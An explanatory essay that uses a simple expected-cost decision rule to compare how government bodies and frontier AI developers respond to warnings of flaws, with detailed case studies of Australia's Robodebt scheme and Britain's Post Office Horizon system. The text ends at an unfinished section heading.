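# How government agencies and commercial AI developers respond to warnings of flaws: a comparison of their incentives

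## How a warned organisation decides whether to stop

Government agencies and companies sometimes learn that an automated system they run is faulty and keep running it. Australia did so with Robodebt, which automatically raised debts against people who had received social security. Britain's state-owned Post Office did so with its accounting system, Horizon. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, now face a similar choice when their own staff or outside testers tell them a model is unsafe.

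The two kinds of organisation face different pressures. A public body (a ministry, agency or state-owned company that runs a system under public authority) has budget targets and usually a minister with a reputation to protect, while an AI developer has rivals, investors and people who might sue. Judging which is under more pressure to carry on requires a common measure for a minister's embarrassment and a lost customer.

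### What counts as a warning

A warning is a specific statement, made to someone with the power to act, that a system is unlawful, inaccurate or unsafe. A complaint that reaches only call centre staff doesn't count. An organisation ships despite a warning when it releases the system, or keeps it running, without fixing the flaw it was warned about.

An organisation's response depends partly on who gives the warning. Lawyers usually give legal warnings in writing, with a date, which makes them awkward to deny later. Technical warnings come from engineers, auditors or testers, and decision-makers without technical training may have to take them on trust. Frontline warnings come from staff who deal with the people affected. These often arrive early, but managers can easily dismiss them because each one on its own is an anecdote.

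The decision also depends on how certain the flaw is. Any competent person can confirm that a statute doesn't permit a calculation, or that a program adds up wrongly whenever two entries arrive at once. Other flaws are only probable. Testers who get a dangerous answer in three conversations out of a thousand have found a real problem, but they can't say how it will affect millions of users. A decider facing a probable flaw can always ask for more evidence, and the request will sound responsible. Military intelligence has long faced the same problem. Copple (2024), in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, argues from Pearl Harbor and the 1973 Yom Kippur War that sorting warnings into "ambiguous" and "unambiguous" gives policymakers a false sense of security, because they plan on a certainty that may not come in time.

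### The decider's sum

The person who decides whether to stop rarely bears all the consequences of being wrong. A department head who switches a system off must explain the missing savings at the next budget meeting. If they leave it running and it fails four years later, public funds cover the compensation and a successor may face the inquiry.

A simple rule describes the position. The decider carries on if

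**S > p × a × C**

S is what the decider would lose now by delaying, withdrawing or repairing the system. The decider weighs this against p, the chance that the flaw becomes known in time to matter; a, the chance that someone then traces it to the decider; and C, what the decider would lose if it were traced.

In an invented example, the decider would lose 10 by stopping. The flaw has a 0.3 chance of coming out, and if it does, there is a 0.2 chance that anyone connects it to the decider, who would then lose 100. The decider's expected loss from carrying on is 0.3 × 0.2 × 100 = 6, which is less than 10, so the decider carries on. If the organisation would lose the whole 100 whoever gets the blame, its expected loss from carrying on is 0.3 × 100 = 30, which is more than 10, so it should stop.

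The decider in this example would decide to stop if a rose above one third, p rose above one half, or the stopping cost fell below 6. The example slightly understates the cost to the organisation of carrying on, because if the flaw comes out, the organisation will have to stop anyway and pay the 10 then. That later cost makes practically no difference to a decider who expects to have changed jobs by then, because it will fall on a successor.

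The rule comes from the economics of crime. In *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968), Becker assumed that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from any other use of their time and resources. On this view, offenders differ from other people in their costs and benefits, and not necessarily in their basic motives. The same calculation applies to an organisation that carries on after a warning, even if doing so is not a crime. Becker also mentioned a common belief among people with judicial experience that the chance of conviction affects offending more than the severity of the punishment does. In the product p × a × C, a ten per cent rise in any term has the same effect, so if this belief is correct, the formula gives p and a too little weight.

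Accounting fraud offers a rough test of how much the personal stake matters, because both the gains and the losses can be measured in money. *Does financial reporting misconduct pay off even when discovered?* (Amiram, Huang and Rajgopal, 2018) compares what American executives gained from serious misreporting after 2003 with what they lost once it was discovered. The average gain was $10 million and the average loss $26.7 million, yet 25.9% of the executives finished ahead despite being caught. Had they known those sums in advance and faced a 25% chance of detection, more than half would have expected to profit, rising to 78% at a 5% chance.

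*The consequences to managers for financial misrepresentation* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) followed all 2,206 people whom US authorities had identified as responsible in enforcement cases between 1978 and 2006. It found that 93% had lost their jobs by the end of the enforcement period, whereas in the later study companies fired only 39% when the misconduct came out. The studies cover different periods and count job losses at different points, but much of the gap is probably due to *a*, which had reached 1 for everyone in the 2008 sample because the authorities had already named them. The later study also shows that being caught mainly harms people who are named, since only 2.7% of the executives in its enforcement cases came out ahead, against 32.1% of those whose companies had restated their accounts. It left out anyone under criminal investigation, so it understates the worst outcomes.

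### When the organisation's own sum favours carrying on

A gap between the decider and the organisation doesn't explain every bad decision. The chemical company DuPont emitted PFOA, a toxic chemical it used in making Teflon, for six decades. In *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, Shapira and Zingales (2017) used internal documents that had come out in court to rule out both ignorance and bad governance as explanations. Polluting was a reasonable bet for the company itself. In a summary for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, they estimated that even managers who foresaw every later legal liability would have gone on polluting as long as they thought the chance of getting caught was below 19%. In the terms of the rule, with *a* set at 1, stopping would have cost a little under a fifth of the eventual liability.

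Such odds were not foolish, because the heavy payments followed what the two researchers call an extreme set of unlikely events, and 3M, which also used the chemical, had escaped comparable liability. DuPont stopped only in 2013, as lawsuits mounted, according to Zingales's business school, Chicago Booth. A manager who approved the emissions in an early decade could expect to be long retired by then, which is why the definition of p has to include the words "in time to matter".

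The company also influenced p. In the 2026 version of the study, Shapira and Zingales examine how litigation, regulation and reputation can all fail to deter at once. In 2017 they had already named a common reason, which is that the company controls most of the information about the harm and decides when to release it. Insiders are often the ones who break that control. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) studied every reported fraud at large US companies between 1996 and 2004 and found that detection depended on employees, journalists and industry regulators more than on investors, auditors or the main securities regulator. An organisation whose staff can't or won't talk therefore has a low p, however serious the flaw.

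### Which pressure moves which term

The pressures on public bodies and AI developers look different, but each affects the decision through one or more of the same four terms.

| Pressure | Term | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Budget targets | S rises | Stopping leaves a gap in savings that someone has promised |
| Ministerial reputation | S rises, and so does C | Stopping admits a failure now; exposure later may end a career |
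| Deniability | a falls | The decider can say later, believably, that nobody passed on the warning |
| Competition and race pressure | S rises | A rival may take customers, or simply get there first, during a delay |
| Investors | S rises before exposure, C after it | A delay disappoints them; a scandal makes them sell |
| Product liability | C rises for the organisation | The maker must compensate people whom a defective product harms |
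| Soft budget constraint | C falls for the organisation | Someone else is likely to pay the bill |

Race pressure is the push to move faster because a rival may get there first. It can raise S even for a company whose customers would all wait.

The entries on reputation and deniability rest on research on blame avoidance, the habit of choosing whatever attracts least blame over whatever works best. Weaver (1986), in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, traced it to voters, who react more strongly to losses than to gains. Politicians therefore work harder at escaping blame than at earning credit. They keep dangerous subjects off the agenda, find scapegoats, shift responsibility to others, and even give up the power to decide. Hood's *The Blame Game* examines the same motive in public administration, where it affects how officials present bad news, design organisations and set up routines. An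 agency that gives policy to one department and delivery to another may have sound reasons for the split, but the split also lets each department blame the other. Hood doesn't regard all of this as harmful, since a dispute over blame sometimes establishes who was responsible.

*Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012) found that people could avoid most of the punishment for an unfair decision by delegating it. Students in Zurich played in groups of four. One player could split 20 points equally or choose an unfair split that gave 9 points each to that player and a partner and 1 each to the other two. The first player could also let the partner choose, and the partner stood to gain just as much from the unfair split. One of the other two could then give up a point to take up to seven points away from the rest of the group. When the partner chose the unfair split, these players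 punished mainly the partner and punished the player who had delegated very little. Players delegated three times as often when punishment was possible as when it wasn't, and in a ten-round version the punishers never became harsher towards delegators.

The stakes were modest (in the one-round games, the first player got 27 Swiss francs from the unfair split before any punishment, and 15 from the equal one), and investigators in real inquiries have more time to think. But everyone in the laboratory could see who had delegated and why it was profitable. A real inquiry has much less evidence about a senior official who never received the memo, so in this respect the experiment may understate the value of deniability.

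The last row of the table comes from *The Soft Budget Constraint*, by the Hungarian economist János Kornai (1986). It describes what happens when an organisation can spend more than it earns because another institution, typically the state, will cover the excess. The more likely a rescue seems, the softer the constraint. Kornai wrote mainly about firms, so the idea isn't confined to ministries.

Kornai's idea should apply to lost savings as well as to compensation. A government willing to pay compensation for a failed system could also cover the savings lost by switching it off, which would lower S along with C. Australian budget practice suggests why that may not happen. According to *How rebuilt institutions can prevent another Robodebt*, a policy brief from the Australian National University, central departments require agencies to find savings every year and to offset any new spending.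 An agency that only delivers services can comply either by becoming more efficient or by getting stricter with the people it pays. Its budget constraint is therefore hard for this year's savings, but soft for later compensation if that comes out of general government funds.

Guriev argues in *Soft budget constraints and state capitalism* that officials who supervise a failing state-owned company prefer to keep it afloat and gamble on a recovery, because selling it would mean recognising the loss and their own failure. They carry on to protect their reputations, and the soft budget gives them the money to do so.

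For private companies, investors can make exposure far more costly than the law does. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, estimated that US firms caught misreporting between 1978 and 2002 lost about 7.5 times as much through damaged reputation as through formal penalties. C is therefore large for the company. How much of it the decider bears depends on whether they hold shares or lose their job, and the same is true of product liability damages.

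### What the rule leaves out

Some deciders carry on because they think the warning is wrong. Organisations receive many warnings, some of them mistaken, and the person giving one may have a grudge or a rival project. King's College London's *When and why are warnings about violent conflict heeded* describes how the researcher Christoph Meyer came to ask whether the literature on such warnings exaggerates their quality and underrates the difficulty of knowing whom to believe. The rule can account for disbelief by giving the sceptical decider a very low p. But if the only evidence for a low p is that the decider carried on, the rule explains nothing, because it would fit any decision. The values of its terms have to be estimated from other evidence, such as budget papers, emails or what happened to people who made similar decisions before.

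The formula also leaves out professional duty. Some lawyers and engineers will refuse to sign whatever the consequences for themselves, and some managers stop a system because it is hurting people. The formula also leaves out the people who benefit while the system runs, though their loss may be a genuine reason to keep it on. Finally, it assumes the decider is indifferent to risk, but an ambitious one may like taking risks.

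### The warnings nobody hears about

Scandals can also make organisations seem more likely to ignore warnings than they are, because a project delayed by a warning rarely makes the news. Suppose 100 organisations receive a sound warning, 80 stop and 20 carry on, and the flaw comes to light in 30% of those 20. The public hears about six cases, and in all six the organisation ignored the warning. People might naturally conclude that organisations nearly always ignore sound warnings, when only one in five did.

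The same filter distorts the other terms. Every known scandal came to light, so deciders who judged p to be low look reckless even where the odds favoured them. Warnings also look clearer in hindsight, because nobody goes back to collect the false alarms that arrived alongside them. *(Mis-)identifying Warnings and the Problem of Hindsight Bias* (Meyer, De Franco and Otto, 2019) examines this problem in the case of the Rwandan genocide, the standard example of a missed chance to prevent mass killing. We can therefore learn a good deal from famous failures about how organisations decide to carry on, but very little about how often they do so. For the same reason, decisions to hold back are worth examining in the rare cases where they become public.

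Four questions make it possible to compare cases. Who received the warning, and how well established was the flaw at the time? What losses would stopping have caused, and who would have borne them? What finally stopped the system, and how long did that take? What consequences did the decision-makers themselves face?

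## Robodebt: savings already counted in the budget

Between 2015 and 2020 the Australian government used Robodebt to reclaim money it believed it had overpaid to people on benefits as far back as the 2010–11 financial year. The Department of Human Services paid benefits and designed the scheme, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for welfare policy and the law behind it. Two inquiries later questioned the officials involved. Catherine Holmes led the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), and the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) examined six people she had referred to it. The inquiries agree about most of the events but disagree about how much blame some of the people deserve.

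### How averaging creates a false debt

Australian law bases benefits on what a person earns in each fortnight. Robodebt instead took the annual wage figure held by the tax office, divided it by 26, and compared the result with the income the person had reported for each fortnight. If the average was higher, the department asked the person to explain the difference, and it billed anyone who couldn't or who never answered.

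In an invented case with simplified rules, a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, loses her job, and claims a benefit for the remaining 13 fortnights, correctly reporting that she has no income. The benefit is A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100. Averaging assigns her A$1,000 of wages in every fortnight, including the 13 when she earned nothing. On that basis she should have received only A$50 a fortnight, so the department bills her for 13 × A$450, or A$5,850. She owes nothing, but she may need payslips from five years ago to prove it.

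Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount all year, but many people on benefits don't. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), an internal Human Services analysis in 2014, before the scheme began, found that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amount staff worked out by hand.

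Before Robodebt, officials seldom used averaging, and when they did, they usually had the recipient's agreement and some other evidence that the wage had been steady. The National Anti-Corruption Commission also heard that compliance officers had long averaged as a "last resort", when a full investigation had left them without enough information. Robodebt used averaging without the investigation. Two of the officials who designed it thought this made no difference in principle, and both inquiries accepted that their belief was honest.

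### The warning that dropped out of the cabinet paper

The idea came from the compliance branch of Human Services, which was under pressure to carry out more reviews. In June 2014 the branch wrote that the law was no obstacle, but the provision it cited allowed averaging only in specific circumstances. Social Services asked its own lawyers, who advised in November 2014 that a debt based on "annual smoothing" might not be consistent with the legislation. The Royal Commission found no evidence that anyone passed this advice to Human Services at the time, according to LSJ, a magazine for Australian lawyers.

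Social Services passed on the objection in January 2015. Mark Withnell, the general manager responsible for compliance at Human Services, sent it to two colleagues with the instruction "DO NOT FORWARD". He then removed any mention of averaging or the need for new legislation from a draft briefing for the minister. The version sent to Scott Morrison, the social services minister, on 12 February did mention legislation, but a reader could easily have missed that averaging was the reason for it. Morrison signed it on 20 February, allowing the two departments to develop the proposal.

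They had less than five weeks. On 26 February Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, told her counterpart at Human Services, Malisa Golightly, that the way income was calculated could not change without legislation. The scheme had not changed, but the next day Withnell told Social Services officials that the revised proposal would not use averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that he also deleted the references to averaging from the budget proposal and added a statement that the way income was assessed would not change.

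On 25 March 2015 the Expenditure Review Committee, the cabinet committee that decides on spending and savings, approved Robodebt as one of 51 social services proposals for that year's budget.

### Why a real repair would have cancelled the savings

Human Services could have made the scheme lawful in two ways, but either would have risked the savings. One was to ask Parliament to change the law. The government could not count on the Senate to pass the change, and senior officials generally understood that a savings measure that needed legislation was less likely to go ahead. Finn Pratt, then head of Social Services, told the Royal Commission that choosing between savings measures meant judging which would pass the Senate and which were worth the "political pain".

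The other way was to have staff investigate each case before averaging anything. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, reports that the department expected 867,000 interventions over three years but had enough staff for fewer than 30,000 manual investigations a year. At that rate the work would have taken about 29 years. The anti-corruption investigators found that Withnell understood that giving up automatic averaging would make the scheme "physically and economically untenable". He agreed in evidence that all the costings assumed automatic averaging whenever a recipient failed to reply.

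Stopping the scheme would therefore have meant replacing nearly all of the promised saving. Published figures for that saving vary, probably because they count different parts of the budget package. ANU describes a A$1.2 billion programme, while Eureka Street's *Robodebt anatomy of a scandal* gives a forecast of A$1.7 billion. Later budgets enlarged the scheme and so raised the cost of stopping it.

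The Department of Finance had approved the costings, and the National Anti-Corruption Commission reasoned that Finance officials must have understood that the savings came from averaging. They saw no problem with it. The cabinet paper didn't mention that Social Services had once thought the method unlawful, so Finance's check of the costings didn't test whether the method was legal.

Measures like Robodebt were routine for the agency. Jacob Priergaard's research, which the ANU brief draws on, found that governments had introduced new welfare compliance measures almost every year for three decades. Officials regarded matching tax and benefit records as the least harmful way to meet the yearly demand for savings. Staff had always checked the results, whereas Robodebt automated everything from the calculation to the debt notice. By then, however, officials assumed they would add another compliance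 measure and were only deciding which one.

This history helps explain why cancelling a single bad measure was so hard. A manager who withdrew Robodebt would still have had a savings target to meet, and few other ways to meet it. Priergaard's findings don't show that the scheme was inevitable, and the ANU brief expressly says they don't excuse breaking the law.

### Bad news that stopped below the top

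Human Services tested the process on about 2,600 people in May and June 2015. Around 60% did not respond, far above the rate assumed in the budget, so averaging would decide far more cases than planned. Staff drafted a briefing on the pilot for the head of the department, Kathryn Campbell, but according to a November email, it would not go to her. The Royal Commission saw two possible explanations, either of which would have made it easier for her to deny knowing the results: someone had told her the results orally because she preferred not to have them in writing, or her staff were afraid to give her bad news.

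Frontline staff saw the problem early too. In early 2016, Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, began raising concerns with her supervisor and then with more senior managers. In January 2017 she wrote to Campbell directly. The Royal Commission found that Campbell failed to engage with what she wrote.

Before Christmas 2016, Human Services was sending more than 20,000 letters a week, and newspapers were reporting on people billed for money they didn't owe. In January 2017 it paused the system to make improvements. The human services minister, Alan Tudge, brought back a manual step before averaging but did not reconsider averaging itself. The Royal Commission accepted that he partly wanted to make the system work better, but concluded from his messages to the prime minister that he also wanted the government to save face.

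It also identified early 2017 as the moment when the government should have abandoned the scheme or changed it drastically. It was becoming clear that the scheme would never reach the promised savings, which weakened the financial case for continuing, but the political case was getting stronger. Ministers had publicly praised the system, and stopping it would have meant admitting that the critics were right. It would also have raised the question of refunds, and each new debt added to the possible bill. In the decision rule, S had shifted from money towards reputation.

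### How the Ombudsman's inquiry became a defence

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened an inquiry in January 2017. Social Services still had its 2014 legal advice. That month it obtained a second opinion from one of the lawyers who had written that advice. The new opinion supported averaging as a last resort. The Royal Commission concluded that this second opinion was wrong and that pressure from a colleague had influenced it.

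On 19 February the Ombudsman's office asked for any legal advice the department held on averaging, and Social Services sent only the new opinion. The Ombudsman's staff then saw the briefing that Morrison had signed in 2015, which referred to legislation, and asked again. On 1 March Social Services sent both opinions, with the false explanation that Human Services had adjusted the process in 2015 to meet its concerns. In April the Ombudsman published a report that gave substantial weight to a letter from Pratt. Pratt, who had not known about the 2014 advice and had not asked, wrote that his department was satisfied that the scheme met legal requirements.

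Both departments kept citing the Ombudsman's report as evidence that Robodebt was lawful. Officials told their new minister, who took over in December 2017, that the legal basis was sound. The Ombudsman's investigation had made it safer for everyone who came later to continue the scheme, since they could point to an independent review.

Roughly four in five reviews took place after the point when the Royal Commission thought the government should have stopped. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) lists about 220,000 reviews under the original online system and about 929,000 under the versions that followed it from early 2017.

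### The draft that nobody finished

On 8 March 2017, a week after Social Services sent its explanation to the Ombudsman, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal ruled that averaging was unlawful because it gave too little evidence for a debt. Human Services did not appeal. The ruling affected only one debt, whereas an appeal could have led to a ruling that affected hundreds of thousands.

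Campbell moved to run Social Services in September 2017. In July 2018, officials there who doubted that averaging was lawful asked the law firm Clayton Utz for advice, and it sent a draft on 14 August. The department paid for the advice but never had it finalised, and the branch manager who had commissioned it did not get it to the minister or Campbell. The Royal Commission thought that the manager must have realised how awkward the advice would be for Campbell, and that she "dithered" until she left the department. Two of her superiors said they had never heard of the draft, and the Commission believed them.

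The draft shows how deniability can arise without a plan. The department had paid for a warning, yet the people with the authority to act on it could truthfully say they hadn't seen it. Nobody had to order the warning suppressed, because it was enough for one official to put off a difficult conversation for a few months.

Lawsuits finally ended the pattern. In February 2019 a recipient named Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court. Human Services recalculated it within days, and the Royal Commission concluded that the department was trying to avoid a ruling on averaging. A second recipient, Deanna Amato, sued in June. The department needed proper legal advice to defend the cases. Government lawyers had already told it in March that Masterton had a good chance of winning. They recommended seeking advice from senior counsel, possibly the Solicitor-General, one of the government's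 most senior legal advisers.

Preparing that request took five months. On 24 September 2019, the Solicitor-General advised that parts of the averaging process did not comply with the law. Officials told the responsible minister, Stuart Robert, on 29 October, and Social Services received the opinion on 7 November. On 19 November, eight weeks after the opinion and five years after the first written legal warning, the government announced that it would no longer raise debts solely from averaged income. The scheme closed in June 2020, and the government agreed to refund the money it had collected through averaging.

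### What the scheme saved

Successive budgets had counted on Robodebt to save A$4.772 billion from 2014–15 to 2021–22. The Royal Commission estimated that it saved A$406 million, or about 8.5% of that amount, according to the Attorney-General's Department summary. Setting the scheme up, running it, suspending it and winding it back cost A$971 million, so the government ended up about A$565 million worse off.

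Some of the shortfall presumably reflects the scheme's early end and the cancelled debts, but the forecasts were also bad. The budget overestimated both the number of debts and their average size. It also assumed that almost everyone would deal with the matter online, but the department had to bring in many temporary staff to answer questions.

These errors matter to the decision because officials weighed the warnings against a forecast that was far too high. With a realistic figure for S, stopping would have looked much cheaper. But correcting the figure would have opened a gap in the budget, so the people best placed to correct it had a reason not to.

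The budget tables did not account for the harm to the people affected. At a press conference in July 2023, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the scheme had raised A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts against about 526,000 people (Department of Social Services transcript, *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*). The Royal Commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after being caught up in the scheme, and was confident that there had been other such deaths.

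### What the officials paid

In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two of the six people referred to it, both retired by then, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Withnell had misled Social Services in 2015, and Wilson had misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission cleared Campbell, Morrison and two other officials of corrupt conduct. It referred nobody for prosecution, because some of the most important admissions came from its own hearings and prosecutors cannot use them in a criminal trial.

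The National Anti-Corruption Commission considered why Withnell, a senior official with a long and distinguished career, would lie to another department. Several witnesses described his boss, Golightly, as a frightening manager who would not tolerate bad news. The investigators thought it most likely that she had demanded a solution to Wilson's objection, and that Withnell was so worn down that he chose "a quieter life" over integrity. Although the government stood to lose more than A$1 billion in planned savings, the immediate consequence of honesty for Withnell may have been little more than another confrontation with Golightly.

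The two inquiries differ most sharply over Morrison. The Royal Commission reasoned that he had been told in the February briefing that the scheme needed legislation, and that the paper he took to cabinet the next month indicated, without explanation, that it didn't. It concluded that he should have asked why, and that by failing to do so he "allowed Cabinet to be misled". It also rejected as untrue his evidence that officials had told him averaging was an established practice.

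Morrison told National Anti-Corruption Commission investigators on oath that departments often disagreed early in drafting a proposal and that ministers left them to settle it. He said he had treated the final paper as the departments' considered advice and saw no relevant inconsistency with the earlier briefing. He also denied saying that he wanted to avoid legislation. The Commission accepted this. It added that officials would probably have reassured him if he had asked, because by then some at Social Services had come to believe the scheme was lawful.

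The inquiries were partly answering different questions, since a minister can fail in his responsibilities without being dishonest. The Royal Commission asked whether Morrison had met his responsibilities as a minister, and the anti-corruption investigators asked whether he had been dishonest.

But one of the arguments in Morrison's favour is weak. The investigators thought that a politician of his experience would have spoken up if he had suspected that the paper was misleading, because he would have foreseen a high chance of early discovery. That assumes a high value of p. In fact, the government kept averaging for more than four and a half years after cabinet approved the scheme, so a minister who guessed that early discovery was unlikely would have been right. Fear of exposure is therefore poor evidence that Morrison suspected nothing, though this doesn't show that he suspected the paper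 was misleading.

Golightly told Wilson that Morrison wanted to proceed without legislation, but the investigators found no evidence that Morrison had said so. Officials seem to have inferred it from the make-up of the Senate and the government's wish for savings. When staff act on a guess about what a minister wants, the minister can later say truthfully that he never asked for it.

### Putting the legal advice in front of cabinet

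In its closing observations, the National Anti-Corruption Commission attributed Withnell's conduct mainly to the compliance branch's "profound ignorance" of social security law, its failure to involve the department's own lawyers properly, a rushed timetable, and the pressure Golightly put on her staff. It attributed Wilson's conduct to a long lack of interest in how Human Services was running the scheme, followed by a decision to support that department's position when the Ombudsman asked questions. It thought competent independent legal advice before the cabinet decision would very likely have prevented the scheme from being approved without new legislation, and perhaps from being approved at all.

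It made no recommendations, because the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme had already proposed the necessary changes. Every budget proposal should now state whether it needs a change in the law, include any legal advice on this, and say whether the government's central legal office agrees with that advice. Departments must finalise draft legal advice within three months or record why they haven't. The Royal Commission also wanted departments to have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman.

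These rules mainly limit deniability, because a minister who has the legal advice attached to the paper can't easily claim not to have known about it, and an official can't hide an objection by editing a paragraph. To address the separate problem of savings estimates, the Royal Commission also recommended giving the Department of Finance the evidence behind the assumptions in compliance measures, so that it could test them. The government accepted all 56 recommendations in 2023, at least in principle. The progress update that the anti-corruption investigators received in February 2026 covered the rules on legal advice but did not mention the recommendation about the Department of Finance.

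Even accurate costings would leave the annual savings target in place, so the ANU brief argues that the recommendations cannot prevent another Robodebt unless the government also reforms the budget process. It suggests bringing policy and service delivery closer together.

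## Post Office Horizon: a state-owned company with commercial targets

Britain's Post Office is a company owned entirely by the government. It has a board, customers it can lose and a target of breaking even, but it also depends on public money. ICL, a British computer firm owned by the Japanese company Fujitsu, supplied its branch accounting system, Horizon. While Robodebt was a matter for government departments and their ministers, Horizon involved a public owner, a commercial board and a private supplier. All three stood to lose if the system stopped, and each could hold the others responsible.

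BBC News' *Vennells told not to make Post Office front page news* puts the number of UK convictions of subpostmasters and other branch staff at 983 between 1999 and 2015. The Post Office brought most of the prosecutions. A public inquiry under Sir Wyn Williams published the first volume of its report, on the human impact and on redress, in July 2025. It found a "real possibility" that 13 people had killed themselves because of what happened to them, according to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*. The other five volumes will cover who decided what. In July 2026, Williams wrote in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* that he was still some months from finishing them and would publish them together. The best evidence so far about those decisions is therefore the documents and testimony the inquiry has released.

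### How a software error became a missing sum

Horizon recorded each transaction at the counter and calculated how much cash and stock the branch should hold. At the end of each trading period, the subpostmaster, usually a self-employed person running the branch under contract, had to make the actual cash and stock match Horizon's figures. If Horizon recorded a £300 cash deposit twice, its figures would include £600 when the customer had handed over only £300, and the branch would appear £300 short although nobody had taken anything.

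The subpostmaster then had to make good the shortfall and had little room to dispute it. *Interim Report into alleged problems with the Horizon system*, by Second Sight, a firm of forensic accountants that the Post Office hired in 2012, noted that branches had no suspense account for disputed sums. The standard contract also stated that the Post Office's investigators looked into only suspected crimes. People who reported an unexplained loss could therefore expect little help in finding its cause. Some hid the shortfall in their accounts and later faced a charge of false accounting.

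The prosecutions made admitting a fault more damaging for the Post Office. A shop that finds a bug in its tills can fix the software and refund its customers. The Post Office had told criminal courts that Horizon's figures were reliable, so a bug also cast doubt on a number of past convictions that grew every year.

### A supplier the government didn't want to lose

Horizon began as a joint project with the Benefits Agency to let people collect welfare benefits at post office counters with a swipe card. ICL's consortium won the contract in 1996 under the private finance initiative, in which the supplier pays for development and earns its money back once the system is running. ICL had underestimated the work. According to a government briefing in the evidence of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2023), ICL's public customers declared it in breach of contract in November 1997.

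By December 1998 the project was nearly three years late, and the prime minister, Tony Blair, had to decide whether to continue it. His adviser Geoff Mulgan wrote in a memo, *Horizon, ICL and the Post Office* (1998), that the options would cost the government roughly the same, and that the social security department expected to save £800 million if the project ended.

Cancelling Horizon would directly affect 270 jobs at ICL, give the company a £200 million loss that year and end its hopes of a stock market flotation. It would probably also force out ICL's chief executive and start a long legal fight. Fujitsu would accuse Britain of bad faith, other large computer projects would find it harder to get private finance, and subpostmasters feared losing their customers. Mulgan accepted that short-term considerations pointed strongly towards a deal. But he thought a deal would leave the Post Office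 with a "hugely expensive, inflexible, inappropriate and possibly unreliable system", and he narrowly favoured risking cancellation.

Blair wrote on the memo that he would favour a deal "but for Geoff's statement that the system itself is flawed", and asked for a clear view on that. Blair (2022), in *First Witness Statement of Sir Anthony Charles Lynton Blair*, told the Inquiry that reliability had been his overriding concern and that he had received the necessary reassurances, such as a letter from Peter Mandelson, the trade secretary. Mandelson (1998), in *BA/POCL Automation Project*, reported that independent experts had pronounced the basic development work "viable, robust". But he was writing to a Treasury minister to argue for going ahead with the project, after a meeting had failed to reach a decision. He also warned in the letter that cancelling would bring political fallout and severely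 damage relations with Fujitsu.

A former minister told the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2022) that the same cabinet post covered both the Post Office and investment from overseas. Stopping Horizon might have been good for the Post Office, but it would plainly have been bad for overseas investment, which gave the minister in that post a reason to want the project to continue.

On 14 December, five days after Mulgan's memo, Blair's private secretary recorded a "clear preference" to avoid cancelling the project (Heywood (1998), *Horizon, ICL and the Post Office*). By Christmas Eve, Mulgan had told Blair that officials, following Blair's instructions, had been trying to keep the government with ICL and Fujitsu while avoiding dependence on an obsolete payment card (Mulgan (1998), *Minute from G Mulgan to PM*).

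The day before, Ian McCartney, a minister in Mandelson's department, had complained to Blair that delay was irritating "a major inward investor" that had offered guarantees of more than £600 million. His letter is also among the papers of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2024). In January ICL's chief executive, Keith Todd, visited the British ambassador in Tokyo, warned of 700 to 900 job losses and said Fujitsu might sell ICL. Mulgan thought Todd's own job was at stake. The ambassador, Wright, passed on Todd's account of the project in the telegram *Project Horizon* (1999) without endorsing it. But Wright did believe that Fujitsu might well abandon ICL, and that failure would inevitably damage Britain's standing as a place to invest. In April Mulgan warned Blair in *Memorandum to Prime Minister from Geoff Mulgan* (1999) that without an agreement Fujitsu would have to book a £300 million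 loss, which would wreck the flotation.

By May 1999 the payment card had been abandoned, and ministers were choosing between an expensive smartcard scheme, a cut-down system for automating the counters, and starting again. HM Treasury's *Note to Prime Minister on Horizon (BA/POCL) Project* listed keeping ICL and Fujitsu "on board if possible" as one of the policy aims. It estimated that the cut-down system would bring an economic return of £845 million and extra public costs of £361 million over ten years, compared with £791 million and £393 million for starting again. These were rough forecasts, and the differences between the two options were small. The Post Office said it would rather end the contract than buy the cut-down system, though the Treasury suspected it was bluffing.

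The government ended up with something close to the cut-down system, and the Post Office accepted it on 24 September 1999, according to a briefing for a meeting with Fujitsu's president (*Submission re SoS meeting with President of Fujitsu on 04/11/1999* (1999)). The Treasury note had described this part of Horizon, which did the branches' accounts, as ready to roll out and relatively simple.

The supplier's future clearly mattered, since it appears in nearly every paper that reached Blair, but it is harder to tell whether it was decisive. The Post Office's chairman, Bain, had urged ministers in December 1998 to go ahead, partly to avoid "protracted, messy and costly litigation". Blair lists relations with Fujitsu and the survival of ICL among several factors, along with value for money and the future of the post office network. He denies that the closure of a Fujitsu plant in his constituency,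 with the loss of 600 jobs, affected the decision.

The warning was also weak, because Mulgan's main complaint concerned the payment card, which the government dropped, and the phrase "possibly unreliable" identified no specific fault. BBC News' *Tony Blair was warned Horizon IT system could be flawed, documents show* reports that no former minister has told the Inquiry they knew of problems that led to false accusations. Mulgan was still calling Horizon "a fairly disastrous project" in May 1999, in a note quoted in ITV News' *The government was advised Horizon was a 'disastrous project'* (2024). Ministers had reason to demand a fresh technical opinion from someone with no stake in the deal, but not to foresee wrongful convictions.

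### Two bugs and an expert witness

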